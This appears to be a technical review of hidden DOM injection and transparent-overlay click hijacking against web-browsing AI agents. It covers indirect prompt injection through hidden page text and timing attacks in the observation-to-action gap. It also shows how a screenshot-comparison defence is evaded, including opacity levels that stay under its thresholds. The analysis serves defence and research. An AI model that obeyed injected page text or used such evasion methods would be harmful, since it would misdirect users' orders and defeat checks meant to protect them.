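# Hidden DOM injection against web-browsing agents, and why screenshot-based defences miss it

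## How a browsing agent sees a page and acts on it

Hidden DOM injection is an attack on AI agents that browse the web. These agents connect a language model to a browser so that the model can click, type and move between pages for a user. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim et al., 2026), a paper on securing these agents, names Perplexity Comet, Chrome Auto Browse and Skyvern as current examples.

The attack is possible because a web page exists in two forms. One is the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements, text and attributes that a browser builds from a page and that scripts can change. The other is the picture on the screen, which the browser draws from that tree. An attacker who changes the tree without changing the picture can give an agent text that no person sees, or alter what a click does. Several defences for agents examine only screenshots, so they can't detect these changes.

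### From code to picture

For example, a small checkout page might have a heading, a line with the item and its price (a kettle, £30), a delivery address field and a blue button labelled "Place Order".

The shop's server sends this page as HTML, a text file of nested tags. The browser turns the tags into the DOM, a tree in which the address field and the button are beneath the form. Each element has attributes, some of which show on the screen, such as the button's label. The form also has an attribute containing the URL to which the browser will send the order, but this URL doesn't appear in the picture.

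The page also comes with styles, which are rules for colour, size, position and stacking order. Rendering turns the DOM and its styles into pixels. The browser works out a rectangle for each element and paints the rectangles from back to front. Scripts can change the DOM afterwards, and the browser repaints whatever looks different. If a script changes only the form's destination, the page looks the same.

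*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses test pages built around this property. Their pop-ups contain ordinary requests, such as a sign-in notice with a "Continue" button, and the harmful destination appears only in the HTML. A defence that inspects the screenshot therefore cannot determine where the button leads.

Browsers also derive the accessibility tree from the DOM. It is a simplified version of the page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It keeps each element's role and name and drops most of the layout. Many agents read it as text because it is short. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field that took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the accessibility tree. The whole checkout page would take about five lines.

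### Content that never reaches the screen

An attacker can add a second button or a sentence of text to the checkout page and hide it in several ways, only some of which leave the element clickable.

The simplest way to hide an element is with a style that stops the browser from drawing it. The element stays in the DOM but doesn't appear on the screen. According to a comparison on the web-design site CSS-Tricks, the two usual settings for this also make an element unclickable. One of them, the "hidden" value of the visibility property, also removes the element from the accessibility tree, according to MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers.

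The browser gives a fully transparent element a rectangle and a place in the stacking order, then paints it with no colour. According to MDN's *opacity CSS property*, the element remains part of the DOM, still registers pointer events and can take keyboard focus.

An element can also be positioned far outside the visible area. Web developers do this, for instance, to give screen readers a label that sighted users don't need, so the text normally stays in the accessibility tree. *Hiding DOM elements*, from the documentation of the accessibility library ally.js, calls content "visually hidden" when it is in that tree but not on the screen. A mouse click can't land on an off-screen element unless scrolling brings it into view.

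A comment is a developer's note inside the HTML, and metadata is information for machines, such as a page description for search engines. Neither is a visual element, so neither has a rectangle on the page. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found instructions to AI systems in both. They also list text that matches its background colour, text in a tiny font and text underneath another element.

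| Hidden item on the checkout page | In the DOM | In the accessibility tree | Can take a mouse click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element the browser does not draw | Yes | No | No |
| Fully transparent element | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Element outside the visible area | Yes | Usually | Only if scrolling can reach it |
| Text in a comment or in metadata | Yes | Generally no | No |

The transparent element can take a click because of hit testing, which is how the browser decides which element receives a click at a given point. Scripts can request the same information, and MDN's *Document* entry describes the result as the topmost element at those coordinates. For clicks, Orvell (2025), in a discussion among web standards editors, points to the rule that the event goes to the topmost target under the pointer. "Topmost" refers to stacking order, not visibility, so a transparent layer above "Place Order"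 receives the click instead of the button. The exception is a layer whose style tells the browser to ignore it for pointer events. According to MDN, the click then goes through to whatever lies beneath.

Browsers are meant to include fully transparent elements in hit testing. A test by the contributor Psychpsyo, in the suite that browser makers share, fails any browser that leaves them out. Ordinary sites also depend on this behaviour, for example when they place an invisible standard control over a decorated one. However, the rules for hit testing have not been fully written down. In reply to a web standards proposal, van Kesteren (2024) was unsure about going ahead "until someone actually defines hit testing".

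### What the agent receives

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, sort the inputs of browsing agents into three kinds.

- **Page text.** The agent gets HTML, an accessibility tree or a summary of one. Agents that run on Playwright MCP, Microsoft's tool for connecting language models to a browser, work this way. Playwright's *Snapshots* shows the format: one line per element, with a short reference such as "e12" that the model can use later.
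- **Screenshots.** The agent gets an image and nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6 worked like this in the desktop experiments of Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*.
- **Both.** Browser-Use, a popular open-source framework, belongs here. The model gets a screenshot together with a list of the page's elements.

Papers use different names for these agents. Zhang and colleagues use "computer-use agent" for agents that get only a screenshot and "browser-use agent" for those that get a screenshot plus an element list. Jiang and colleagues use "browser-use agent" for all three kinds, and Zverev and colleagues use it mostly for agents that read accessibility snapshots.

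The information each input leaves out matters more. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of web agents on old versions of websites, prints one early Wikipedia page as HTML, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The HTML opens with a block of metadata and includes the address behind each link. The printed accessibility tree begins at the heading and marks the links as clickable, but omits their addresses. The screenshot shows only the text of the links.

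Accessibility trees also have a gap, since they poorly represent which elements cover others. *Building Browser Agents* warns that an agent may then click on background elements while a dialog is open, which is one reason designers combine the tree with screenshots. Playwright's documentation still recommends text for most pages because it costs less and needs no vision model. Playwright's *Vision Mode* is for cases where the tree doesn't help, such as maps and charts. Agents therefore have a practical reason to keep reading the tree, which can contain hidden text.

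### How the agent clicks

Some agents click by outputting the coordinates of a point on the screen. The system sends a mouse click to that point, and the browser uses hit testing to find the element that receives it. The model may have written "click Place Order" in its reasoning, but only the coordinates reach the browser. Xu's agent worked this way.

The alternative, and the default in Playwright MCP, is to click on a named element. The model returns a reference such as "e12", and the tool looks up that element in the DOM. If the reference is stale, the tool returns an error with an instruction to take a new snapshot. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists the checks before an ordinary click: the element must be visible, enabled, not moving, and the hit target at the click point. The last check detects overlays that would capture the click. If a transparent layer covered "Place Order", a Playwright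 click on the button would time out rather than land on the layer, unless the caller had switched the checks off.

An element can count as "visible" in that list even if a person cannot see it, though. Playwright treats any element with a non-empty rectangle as visible unless its style hides it outright, and the documentation explicitly includes fully transparent elements. A transparent button that the model picks by name would pass this check.

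What an agent takes as input and how it acts on a page are separate design choices. Midscene, another open-source framework, takes in page structure but clicks at coordinates. Jiang and colleagues found it as easy to misdirect through layout changes as agents that receive only screenshots.

### Attacks on reading and attacks on clicking

An attacker can use hidden changes to the DOM to alter what the agent reads or what its clicks do. When the attack targets clicks, the agent's view of the page still looks correct.

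The usual attack on how an agent reads a page is prompt injection, which is text in outside content that a language model follows as if its user had written it. When the text arrives through a web page, the literature often calls this "indirect" prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues trace the weakness to the way applications build the model's input. Applications combine the developer's instructions and the page's text into one stretch of natural language, where nothing reliably marks where instructions end and data begins. Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a shop page on which a customer review contains an order to send an email. The review appears as a line in the accessibility snapshot, next to the price and the saved card. The review in their example is visible on the page, but the same sentence in an off-screen element would reach the model in the same way.

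Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on what the agent takes as input. An agent that reads raw HTML receives a sentence hidden in an HTML comment, but one that reads the accessibility tree normally doesn't. Both receive a sentence in an off-screen element. An agent that works from screenshots alone receives neither sentence, because neither appears in the image, so it is safe from attacks that rely on the model reading hidden text. But a screenshot check added to an agent that reads page text examines the image rather than the text the model read.

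Attacks on clicking, by contrast, expose the agent that works from screenshots and coordinates, because it has no information about the elements under the point it picks. Xu put a transparent layer over a checkout button and sent the agent's order to the wrong address without changing a pixel. Clicking a named element gives some protection against such a layer, but none if the attacker leaves the button where it is and changes the destination of its form.

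Many attacks on clicking also exploit timing. TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use", is a flaw in which something is checked, then changes before it is used. In the classic file-system example, a privileged program confirms that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between those two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. For a browsing agent, the check is the capture of the page and the use is the click. The time between them, called the observation-to-action gap, often lasts seconds because a language model has to produce an answer before the agent can click.

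Jiang and colleagues put the condition formally. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the page at the check, *s*<sub>u</sub> its state at the use, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value to which action *a* refers in state *s*. The flaw is present when

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

To satisfy this, a page change during the gap must give the same action a different target, as when a click at the same point lands on an element that now covers "Place Order". Operating systems deal with the file version of this problem by holding on to the file itself rather than its name, or by merging check and use into one step. A screen coordinate is like the file name, and an element reference is closer to the file itself. The second remedy is not available to a browsing agent because browsers have no standard way for an outside program to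 freeze a page while the program decides what to do.

Timing and invisibility are separate, however. A pop-up that appears after the screenshot relies on timing but is visible, so a second screenshot would show it. A transparent layer that covers the button from the moment the page loads doesn't rely on timing, because even the first screenshot doesn't show it. If an attacker combines the two by adding a transparent layer after the screenshot, even inspecting the DOM at the moment of capture won't reveal it.

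### Who can alter the page

The owner of a site controls everything on it, including text, styles, scripts and timing. Jiang and colleagues assume the attacker owns the site, which the agent might reach through a search result or an advertisement. A dishonest owner has little need to put transparent layers over the site's own buttons, since a button doesn't show where it leads anyway.

People who post on someone else's site have much less power. On a well-run site they can add text or images, and Zverev and colleagues treat anything richer, such as working HTML, as a security hole in the site itself. Text or images are enough for prompt injection but not normally for an attack on the agent's clicks. Advertisers often get a frame, which is a separate document inside the page. The browser's same-origin policy, which limits how code from one site can touch content from another, keeps the frame's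 scripts away from the checkout form. The agent can still read the frame's text. Playwright's snapshots, for example, include references for elements inside frames.

If a shop loads another company's analytics or payment script directly into its page, that script has the same control over the DOM as the shop's own code. An attacker who compromises the supplier can therefore change the page of every shop that loads the script. A browser extension with the right permissions can change pages on any site the user visits. Xu describes one that waits for a payment to begin and then changes where the order goes.

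The last attacker is a program on the user's machine. Xu assumes it runs with the user's ordinary rights, without administrator access, and can edit a page through the browser's debugging interface. It can't touch the agent's code, its instructions or its connection to the model. This is a strong assumption, since a program with those rights can usually also read the user's files. But a compromised script on the checkout page could add the same transparent layer without such a program.

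## A transparent layer over a checkout button

Xu tested a transparent layer in an April 2026 preprint on agents that operate a whole desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks. The attack, which Xu calls "Primitive C", changes only the DOM of a web page, whereas Primitives A and B put a visible window on the screen while the model is working.

### The experiment

Xu ran a small checkout form on the test machine and opened it in Chromium. The form had a large blue "Place Order" button, and in each trial the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had to click it.

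1. The agent captured a screenshot. The attacker's layer was already in the DOM, as an empty element the size of the browser's viewing area. Its style stopped the browser from drawing it, so at this point it couldn't take a click.
2. One second later, a script changed that style, and the layer now lay above everything else on the page. It had no colour, so the screen looked exactly as before.
3. The model, working from the first screenshot, picked a point on the blue button, and the system sent a click there.
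4. Hit testing gave the click to the layer, which submitted the order form to the attacker's address instead of the shop's.

The agent reported that it had clicked "Place Order". Xu counted a trial as a success for the attacker if the order arrived at the attacker's address, which happened in all 45 trials. Xu also recorded whether the click landed in the attacker's area, but that figure means little here because the layer covered the whole page.

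With other models in the same agent, the attack succeeded in all 45 trials for Qwen3.6-plus and in 41 of 45 (91.1%) for GPT-4o. Xu does not explain GPT-4o's four exceptions. The layer's size probably helps explain why the attack worked on all three models. Primitive B's window covered only the area around the button, and Qwen3.6-plus missed it every time by aiming slightly too low.

The evidence is narrow, though. It comes from a single-author preprint, and the 45 trials are 15 repeats each of three similar tasks on one local page. The repeats show that the attack works reliably on that page, but they are weak evidence that it would work on real shops. The attacker's address was also another path on the same test server, so browser rules about sending data to a different site never applied.

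The timing was artificial too. Xu's software both took the screenshot and switched the layer on one second later, but a real attacker wouldn't normally know when the agent had taken its screenshot. Xu describes a malicious browser extension that acts one second after the screenshot, but doesn't explain how it would detect that moment. In *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which covers Android phones, the attacker avoids this problem by measuring an agent's usual delays in advance on a similar device. The malicious app can then time its change from the moment the agent opens the app.

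### How long the attacker has

Xu measured the observation-to-action gap separately, on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work such as managing files and running terminal commands. The agent again used Claude Opus 4.6. If *T*<sub>obs</sub> is the moment of the screenshot and *T*<sub>act</sub> the moment when the system sends the click, the gap is

Δ = *T*<sub>act</sub> − *T*<sub>obs</sub>.

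Δ averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds and a range from 3.18 to 13.23. An attacker who changes the page one second after the screenshot therefore has 5.51 seconds left on average, and 2.18 in the fastest task. A browser needs only tens of milliseconds to apply the change.

Ten tasks with one model on one virtual machine can't give a precise average for agents in general. The mean gap was shorter, at 4.06 seconds, in the trials of Primitive B on the checkout page. But the attack doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even half the shortest gap in Xu's sample would leave the attacker more than half a second. Qian and colleagues found similar delays in six Android agents, from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds.

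### Visual atomicity

In computing, an operation is atomic if nothing else can intervene between its beginning and its end. Qian and colleagues use "visual atomicity" for the assumption that the interface stays the same from the agent's observation to its action. Xu defines a breach of this assumption, a "visual atomicity violation", more narrowly. A click at point *c* is a violation if there is an element *e*\* for which two conditions hold:

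- *c* lies inside the rectangle of *e*\* at *T*<sub>obs</sub>, which makes *e*\* the element the agent meant to click; and
- a different element, under the attacker's control, occupies *c* at *T*<sub>act</sub> and receives the click.

Xu also requires that the state of the interface at *c* changed between the two times. The table shows how these requirements apply to three ways of misdirecting the same order.

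| Attack on "Place Order" | Point is inside the button's rectangle at *T*<sub>obs</sub> | A different element receives the click | State changes during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer switched on after the screenshot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer active since the page loaded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Form's destination changed after the screenshot | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first attack, the one in the experiment, meets every requirement. In the third attack, the real button receives the click, but the order still goes to the attacker. The definition seems to exclude this case, even though the malicious extension that motivates Xu's experiment would work this way.

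The preprint is also inconsistent about what the experiment changed. The description of the set-up includes a layer that intercepts the click, but the caption to the before-and-after screenshots says that only the form's destination changed. Both could be true if the layer's script changed the destination as it submitted the form. The description of the layer is probably more reliable because it is much more detailed.

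The second attack meets both formal conditions because the button keeps its rectangle underneath the layer. Only the added requirement of a change excludes the attack.

Qian and colleagues make a broader assumption, that the whole interface state is the same at both times. If that state includes the DOM, a new form destination breaks the assumption, but so does a blinking cursor. A more useful test would compare what the click does with what the page leads the user to expect. That would cover all three attacks, although it is much harder to automate than comparing two elements.

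### What the agent adds to the attacker's power

Xu's attacker already runs programs with the user's rights. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, its developers don't try to defend against such an attacker, because no application can offer a serious guarantee against someone who can replace its program files. The developers take the same view of malicious extensions installed by software on the machine.

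An attacker in this position doesn't need an agent. The malicious program could change the form before a human buyer clicked on it, or submit an order itself. A person would probably also be fooled by Xu's layer, since the page looks the same to both. Xu didn't test people, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a language model. So Primitive C is better evidence that agents inherit an old weakness of web pages than that they create a new one.

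The agent may still make the attack harder to investigate. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that online services can't reliably tell an agent's actions from its user's. In Xu's experiment, the agent's report would also mislead an investigator, because it described a normal click on "Place Order".

The Android attack is different because it lets the attacker do things through the agent that the attacker couldn't do alone. The malicious app in Qian and colleagues' study had no dangerous permissions, the kind that protect data such as text messages and contacts. It showed the agent a harmless screen, waited for the agent to observe it, and then brought another app to the front so that the agent tapped a button there instead. Android normally keeps apps apart, but an agent can tap in all of them. Through the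 agent, the malicious app could send text messages and uninstall other apps. Attacks that redirected a single tap succeeded every time on all six agents.

A compromised script on the checkout page doesn't need an agent for this particular theft either, since it can already alter the order form.

### Whether the attack needs the gap

Xu attributes Primitive C's success to timing, arguing that the agent acts on an outdated screenshot. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a screenshot taken with the layer already active would have looked the same. A layer active from page load should therefore work just as well against an agent that relies on screenshots, though this is an inference. Xu reports no trials that switched the layer on before the screenshot, which would have tested it.

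A layer that covered the whole page and was active from the start would intercept the agent's first click, even if the agent was only trying to fill in the address field. The attacker could avoid this by making the layer the size of the button.

The delay would help the attacker mainly against an agent that inspects the DOM or uses hit testing when it observes the page. It offers no obvious advantage against an agent that relies on screenshots alone. A fresh screenshot just before the click, the basis of Xu's own defence, can't reveal the transparent layer.

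Jones and colleagues, whose study focuses on OpenAI's Operator agent, also treat overlay attacks and timing (TOCTOU) attacks as different kinds of mismatch between what an agent perceives and what it does. Their clickjacking case uses visual overlays that mislead the agent's reasoning, so it doesn't test a layer that changes nothing on the screen.

### Clickjacking of human users

When the target is a person, this attack is called clickjacking. The attacker gets the person to click on one web page but routes the click to another, commonly by loading the second page in a transparent frame over something the person wants to click. Huang and Jackson's *Clickjacking Attacks Unresolved* credits Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman with first describing it in 2008.

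The standard account of the attack and its defences is by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*. One of their examples is a page with a "claim your free iPad" button underneath a transparent Facebook "Like" button. Anyone who tries to claim the iPad "likes" the attacker's site instead, and their friends see a post about it. Huang and colleagues divide clickjacking into three kinds, according to what the attacker interferes with:

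- **The target.** The attacker hides the element that will receive the click, or covers part of it, such as the amount next to a "Pay" button.
- **The pointer.** The attacker draws a false cursor away from the real one, so that people misjudge where they are clicking.
- **The timing.** The attacker changes what is under the pointer just before an expected click.

The final analysis of these attacks covered 2,064 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. A false cursor led 43% of one group to click a button that would have given a website access to their webcam, compared with 5% of a group who saw the same button without the trick. A timing attack succeeded against 47% of the participants who faced it. It had them double-click a harmless button, and between the two clicks it placed a window asking for access to their Google account under the pointer.

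A third attack, a fast clicking game, got 98% of participants to click a "Like" button. But 98% also clicked when the researchers left out the clickjacking and made the button the next target in the game, so habit explains the result better than hidden elements do.

Clickjacking still affects people. Security researcher Marek Tóth found that popular password-manager extensions were vulnerable to DOM-based clickjacking (The Hacker News, 2025). Under certain conditions, a single click on a malicious site could expose login details, two-factor codes and credit card data.

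Xu's attack belongs to this family but reverses which element is hidden. In the "Like" example, the attacker hides the button that receives the click and shows a decoy. In Xu's experiment, the real button stays visible and the attacker's own element is hidden. The "Like" attacker also needs the victim's click because browsers don't let one site press buttons on another, whereas Xu's attacker already controls the page with the button. Both differences affect which of the old defences still help.

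### Which defences carry over to agents

In the most widely used defence, a site forbids other sites from loading its pages in a frame. The browser enforces this whoever is clicking, so it protects agents and people equally from the classic transparent frame. This restriction doesn't stop Xu's layer, which is part of the checkout page and needs no frame.

Huang and colleagues proposed a stricter defence called InContext. A site marks its sensitive elements, and before the browser delivers a click to one of them, it compares a screenshot of that part of the screen with an image of the element drawn on its own. If the two differ, the user can't have seen the element properly, and the browser cancels the click. This would catch the transparent "Like" button, because the screenshot shows the iPad offer instead.

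InContext wouldn't stop Xu's attack, because the browser compares the images only when a click is about to reach the marked element, and here the click goes to the layer. Even if the browser did compare them, "Place Order" would look exactly as it should. If the attacker changed the form's destination instead, the click would reach the marked button, but the images would still match.

Timing defences protect people better than agents. Huang and colleagues had the Google window ignore clicks until it had been fully visible for a short time. A delay of 250 milliseconds cut the success rate of the double-click attack from 47% to 2%, and 500 milliseconds cut it to 1%. These delays work because people notice a change within a fraction of a second. An agent won't notice until its next screenshot, and Xu's shortest gap between screenshot and click was over three seconds. A window that appeared one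 second after the screenshot would have been visible for more than two seconds by the time the click arrived, longer than either delay.

Another of their defences ignores clicks until the pointer has moved onto the sensitive element from outside. It stopped the double-click attack for all 88 people given the defence. But an agent usually moves its pointer to the chosen point immediately before clicking, so it would normally meet this condition without looking at the page again. A stricter version also requires a wait after the pointer arrives. That would probably reject many of an agent's legitimate clicks, because software can move and click almost at once.

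Protection against false cursors matters less for agents that output coordinates, because they don't rely on the visible pointer to aim their clicks.

Some browsers now have a built-in check that lets content inside a frame detect whether anything is covering or altering it, according to web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best*. An advertiser can use this check to ignore clicks unless the advert has been visible for, say, 800 milliseconds. Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari.

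But the check concerns what a person can see, so it is of limited use against a transparent layer. Web Platform Tests, the suite that browser makers share, includes a case in which one element covers another and then becomes fully transparent. To pass, a browser must report the element underneath as visible. A button under such a layer would therefore pass the check even though the layer intercepts its clicks. The test doesn't cover a layer that merely has no background colour, and Xu's description doesn't make clear which kind the experiment used.

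Hit testing is more promising. According to web.dev, a page can already use it to check whether something covers one of its own elements, and Playwright uses the same principle in its check before an ordinary click. A check immediately before the click would detect Xu's layer whether it had been there for one second or since the page loaded, but it would miss a changed form destination.

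## Comparing screenshots before each click

Xu's own defence, pre-execution UI state verification (PUSV), takes a second screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. If the two differ too much, PUSV cancels the click. In the main tests, which used Claude Opus 4.6, PUSV stopped every attack that put a visible window on the screen, but only 1 of 45 attacks that used the transparent layer.

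Better settings wouldn't fix this. Two pages that look the same produce the same screenshot, so a check that has only the screenshot must treat them alike.

### What PUSV compares

PUSV is a 180-line Python program that runs between the agent and the mouse. It doesn't change the model or its instructions. Before each click, it makes three comparisons, any one of which can cancel the click.

- PUSV cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels, centred on the click point, out of each screenshot. It converts both squares to grey and computes a similarity score. A score below 0.92 cancels the click.
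- Outside that square, PUSV counts the pixels whose grey value changed by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. If they make up more than 0.2% of the picture, it cancels the click.
- PUSV also gets a list of open windows from the operating system at both times. It cancels the click if a new window has "security", "alert", "warning", "zenity" or "systemoverlay" in its title.

Together these steps take less than 0.1 seconds, mostly to take the new screenshot. Xu decided against a second language model for the check because it would add about five seconds to every action.

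The score for the square is the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are. Take the same small area in both images, and let μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> be its mean brightness in each, σ<sub>1</sub>² and σ<sub>2</sub>² the variances, and σ<sub>12</sub> the covariance. Then

SSIM = [(2μ<sub>1</sub>μ<sub>2</sub> + *C*<sub>1</sub>)(2σ<sub>12</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>)] / [(μ<sub>1</sub>² + μ<sub>2</sub>² + *C*<sub>1</sub>)(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² + *C*<sub>2</sub>)].

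The constants *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> prevent division by zero. Their usual values are about 6.5 and 58.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The terms in μ compare brightness, and the terms in σ compare contrast and pattern, so new text or a new edge lowers the score. The original version of SSIM computes the score for the 11-by-11-pixel area around each pixel and averages the results. If the two images are identical, μ<sub>1</sub> = μ<sub>2</sub> and σ<sub>12</sub> = σ<sub>1</sub>² = σ<sub>2</sub>², so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the score is exactly 1.

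*Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that lower scores don't always match what a person would notice. If a black area lightens from 0 to 2, nobody can see the change, but the formula gives 0.62 and PUSV would cancel the click. If a plain white area turns a clearly visible grey, from 255 to 170, the score is 0.923 and the click goes ahead. The second comparison wouldn't detect that change either, because it leaves out the square. Conversion to grey can also hide colour changes, because different colours can have the same grey value. *Understanding SSIM* gives pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99.

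### Two attacks with visible windows

In Primitive A, the notification overlay, a program opens a window one second after the agent takes a screenshot. Xu tried a notification in the top right corner, a warning dialog in the middle of the screen, and a full-screen window. The agent's tasks were to delete a file, run a terminal command, and submit a web form.

Primitive B is a window swap. The attacker's program prepares a window at the position of the "Place Order" button but keeps it hidden. One second after the screenshot, the program raises the window above the browser. The window is a red rectangle, 210 by 80 pixels, with a label about a $9,999 transfer or a similar message.

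The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Each row covers 45 trials without PUSV and 45 with it.

| What appeared after the screenshot | Redirected clicks without PUSV | Trials that PUSV stopped | Comparison that detected the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner notification | 0 | 45 | Rest of the screen (1.1% changed) |
| Warning dialog | 0 | 45 | Rest of the screen (8.9% changed) |
| Full-screen window | 30 | 45 | Square in 30 trials, rest of the screen in 15 |
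| Swapped window | 45 | 45 | Square (mean SSIM 0.54) |
| Transparent layer | 45 | 1 | Rest of the screen (0.4% changed) |

PUSV stopped the notification overlay in all 135 trials, but 90 of those trials are weak evidence for it. They used a corner notification or a dialog, and neither had redirected a single click without PUSV. The corner notification was too far from the click point. Xu writes that the dialog usually led the agent to report that it couldn't continue. This is odd, because the dialog was supposed to open after the screenshot that the model was using. The full-screen window and the swapped window are better tests, and PUSV stopped all 90 trials of those two attacks.

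The list of windows stopped nothing that the two picture comparisons hadn't already caught, and an attacker could easily get around it by choosing a harmless title. One of the five keywords, "zenity", is the name of the program that drew the test dialog. The swapped window also got past the list check because, according to Xu, it was already listed when the agent took the first screenshot.

Xu argues that PUSV needs to compare the square as well as the rest of the screen, because the swapped window changed pixels only inside the square. The preprint's coordinates contradict this. The planned click was 140 pixels from the left edge, so the square ended at 220, but the window extended to 310. The part outside the square was 90 by 80 pixels, which is 0.35% of a 1920 by 1080 screen and above the 0.2% threshold. Comparing the rest of the screen should therefore have detected the swap too, unless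 the page underneath had nearly the same grey value as the red window. That comparison alone might then have stopped all 180 attacks with visible windows.

PUSV also stopped every window swap against GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus. Its only miss in their full-screen trials came when Qwen3.6-plus took 35.2 seconds to act and the attacker's window had already closed itself. PUSV had nothing to detect, but no window was left to take the click. The preprint reports a result of 99.3% for Qwen3.6-plus, although 44 out of 45 is 97.8%.

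### Why the transparent layer passes

Browsers combine an element with whatever lies beneath it by a process called compositing. W3C's *Compositing and Blending Module Level 2*, a draft web standard, gives the basic formula for each pixel:

*c* = *C*<sub>s</sub>α<sub>s</sub> + *C*<sub>b</sub>α<sub>b</sub>(1 − α<sub>s</sub>).

*C*<sub>s</sub> and α<sub>s</sub> are the colour and opacity of the element on top, and *C*<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>b</sub> are those of the background. The checkout page is opaque, so α<sub>b</sub> = 1. The transparent layer has α<sub>s</sub> = 0, so the formula multiplies the layer's colour by zero and leaves *c* = *C*<sub>b</sub>. A blue button with red, green and blue values of (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) therefore keeps those values. An element with no background colour and no content has the same effect as a fully transparent one.

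The two screenshots are therefore identical unless something else on the screen changes, so SSIM is 1 and 0% of the pixels differ. The list of windows doesn't reveal the layer either, because the layer is part of a web page and not a window. In Xu's trials, SSIM was about 1.0, and the order went to the attacker in 44 of 45. In the other trial, 0.4% of the pixels outside the square had changed, which Xu attributes to animation in the browser.

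A change to the form's destination would pass for the same reason. Xu acknowledges that PUSV can't detect a replacement button that looks identical but does something different.

The layer wouldn't need to be fully transparent. A black layer at 7% opacity would darken a white page by 18 grey levels, which is under PUSV's limit of 20. Inside the square, SSIM would stay above 0.99.

### False alarms and a narrow margin

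Xu reports "zero false positives" because PUSV cancelled nothing in 30 trials without an attacker. Thirty trials are too few to support a strong claim. If PUSV wrongly cancelled one click in ten, it would still get through 30 clicks without a false alarm about 4% of the time.

The transparent-layer trials provide better evidence because their pages looked normal. Xu writes that the animation would have set off the alarm even without an attack, so it was a false alarm, although it appears in the results as an interception. The preprint reports one such alarm in the 45 trials of each of the three models. Adding the 30 trials without an attacker gives 3 false alarms in 165 clicks, or 1.8%. At that rate, about 30% of tasks with 20 clicks would have at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent.

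The preprint describes the 0.4% change as normal browser noise. But in the trials without an attacker the change was always below 0.04%, so those trials probably didn't include ordinary animated pages. The 0.2% threshold is strict for the web. It corresponds to about 4,100 pixels on Xu's screen, or a 64-by-64 square, while an animated advert of 300 by 250 pixels takes up 3.6% of the screen.

A genuine notification as large as the one in the test would also cancel the click, because PUSV detects change but cannot judge whether the change is harmful. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found a similar problem with programs that AI agents write and leave to run unattended. Their monitor, built from records of normal runs, missed at most 18% of failures in three kinds of task. But when they changed the environment and the program kept working, the monitor raised an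 alarm in 52% to 69% of cases.

The threshold for the square has the opposite problem, because some attacks come close to passing. Xu claims a margin of at least 0.28 between the threshold of 0.92 and the highest score under attack, based on the full-screen window's score of 0.632. But later in the preprint, the scores for the swapped window range from 0.41 to 0.89, which leaves a margin of 0.03. In 15 of the full-screen trials the square didn't set off the alarm, so those scores must have been at least 0.92.

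The 0.89 may come from GPT-4o, whose click points were lower than Claude's. At its lowest click point, the square would have contained only a 25-pixel-high strip of the attacker's window. Xu didn't test smaller windows, but one placed under the click point might raise the score in the same way, and the comparison of the rest of the screen would not cover any part of it inside the square.

### Why a better detector would not help

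Stricter thresholds could improve PUSV's results against visible windows, but they would also cause more false alarms. They can't help it detect the transparent layer, because that layer doesn't change the screenshot. Every defence that relies only on screenshots has the same limitation.

Let *R*(*s*) be the picture that the browser draws from a page in state *s*, and let *D* be any procedure that takes a picture and decides whether to raise an alarm. Suppose *s*<sub>1</sub> is the normal checkout page and *s*<sub>2</sub> is the same page with the transparent layer. Then

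*R*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) = *R*(*s*<sub>2</sub>), so *D*(*R*(*s*<sub>1</sub>)) = *D*(*R*(*s*<sub>2</sub>)).

Many different DOM states produce the same picture, so no analysis of the pixels can recover the difference between *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. Changing the threshold or replacing SSIM with a more capable vision model gives a different *D*, but its answers for the two pages still match. If the model's answers are partly random, they may vary between runs, but the probability of an alarm is the same for both pages. A user who has to approve the click from the same screenshot can't tell the pages apart either.

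Real screenshots also vary for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as clocks and adverts, so the argument has to be stated in terms of probabilities. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the distribution of screenshots without the attack and *P*<sub>2</sub> the distribution with it. For any detector, let *A* be the set of screenshots that set off its alarm. Its false alarm rate is *P*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) and its detection rate is *P*<sub>2</sub>(*A*).

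The total variation distance, TV(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. Since *A* is one such set,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>).

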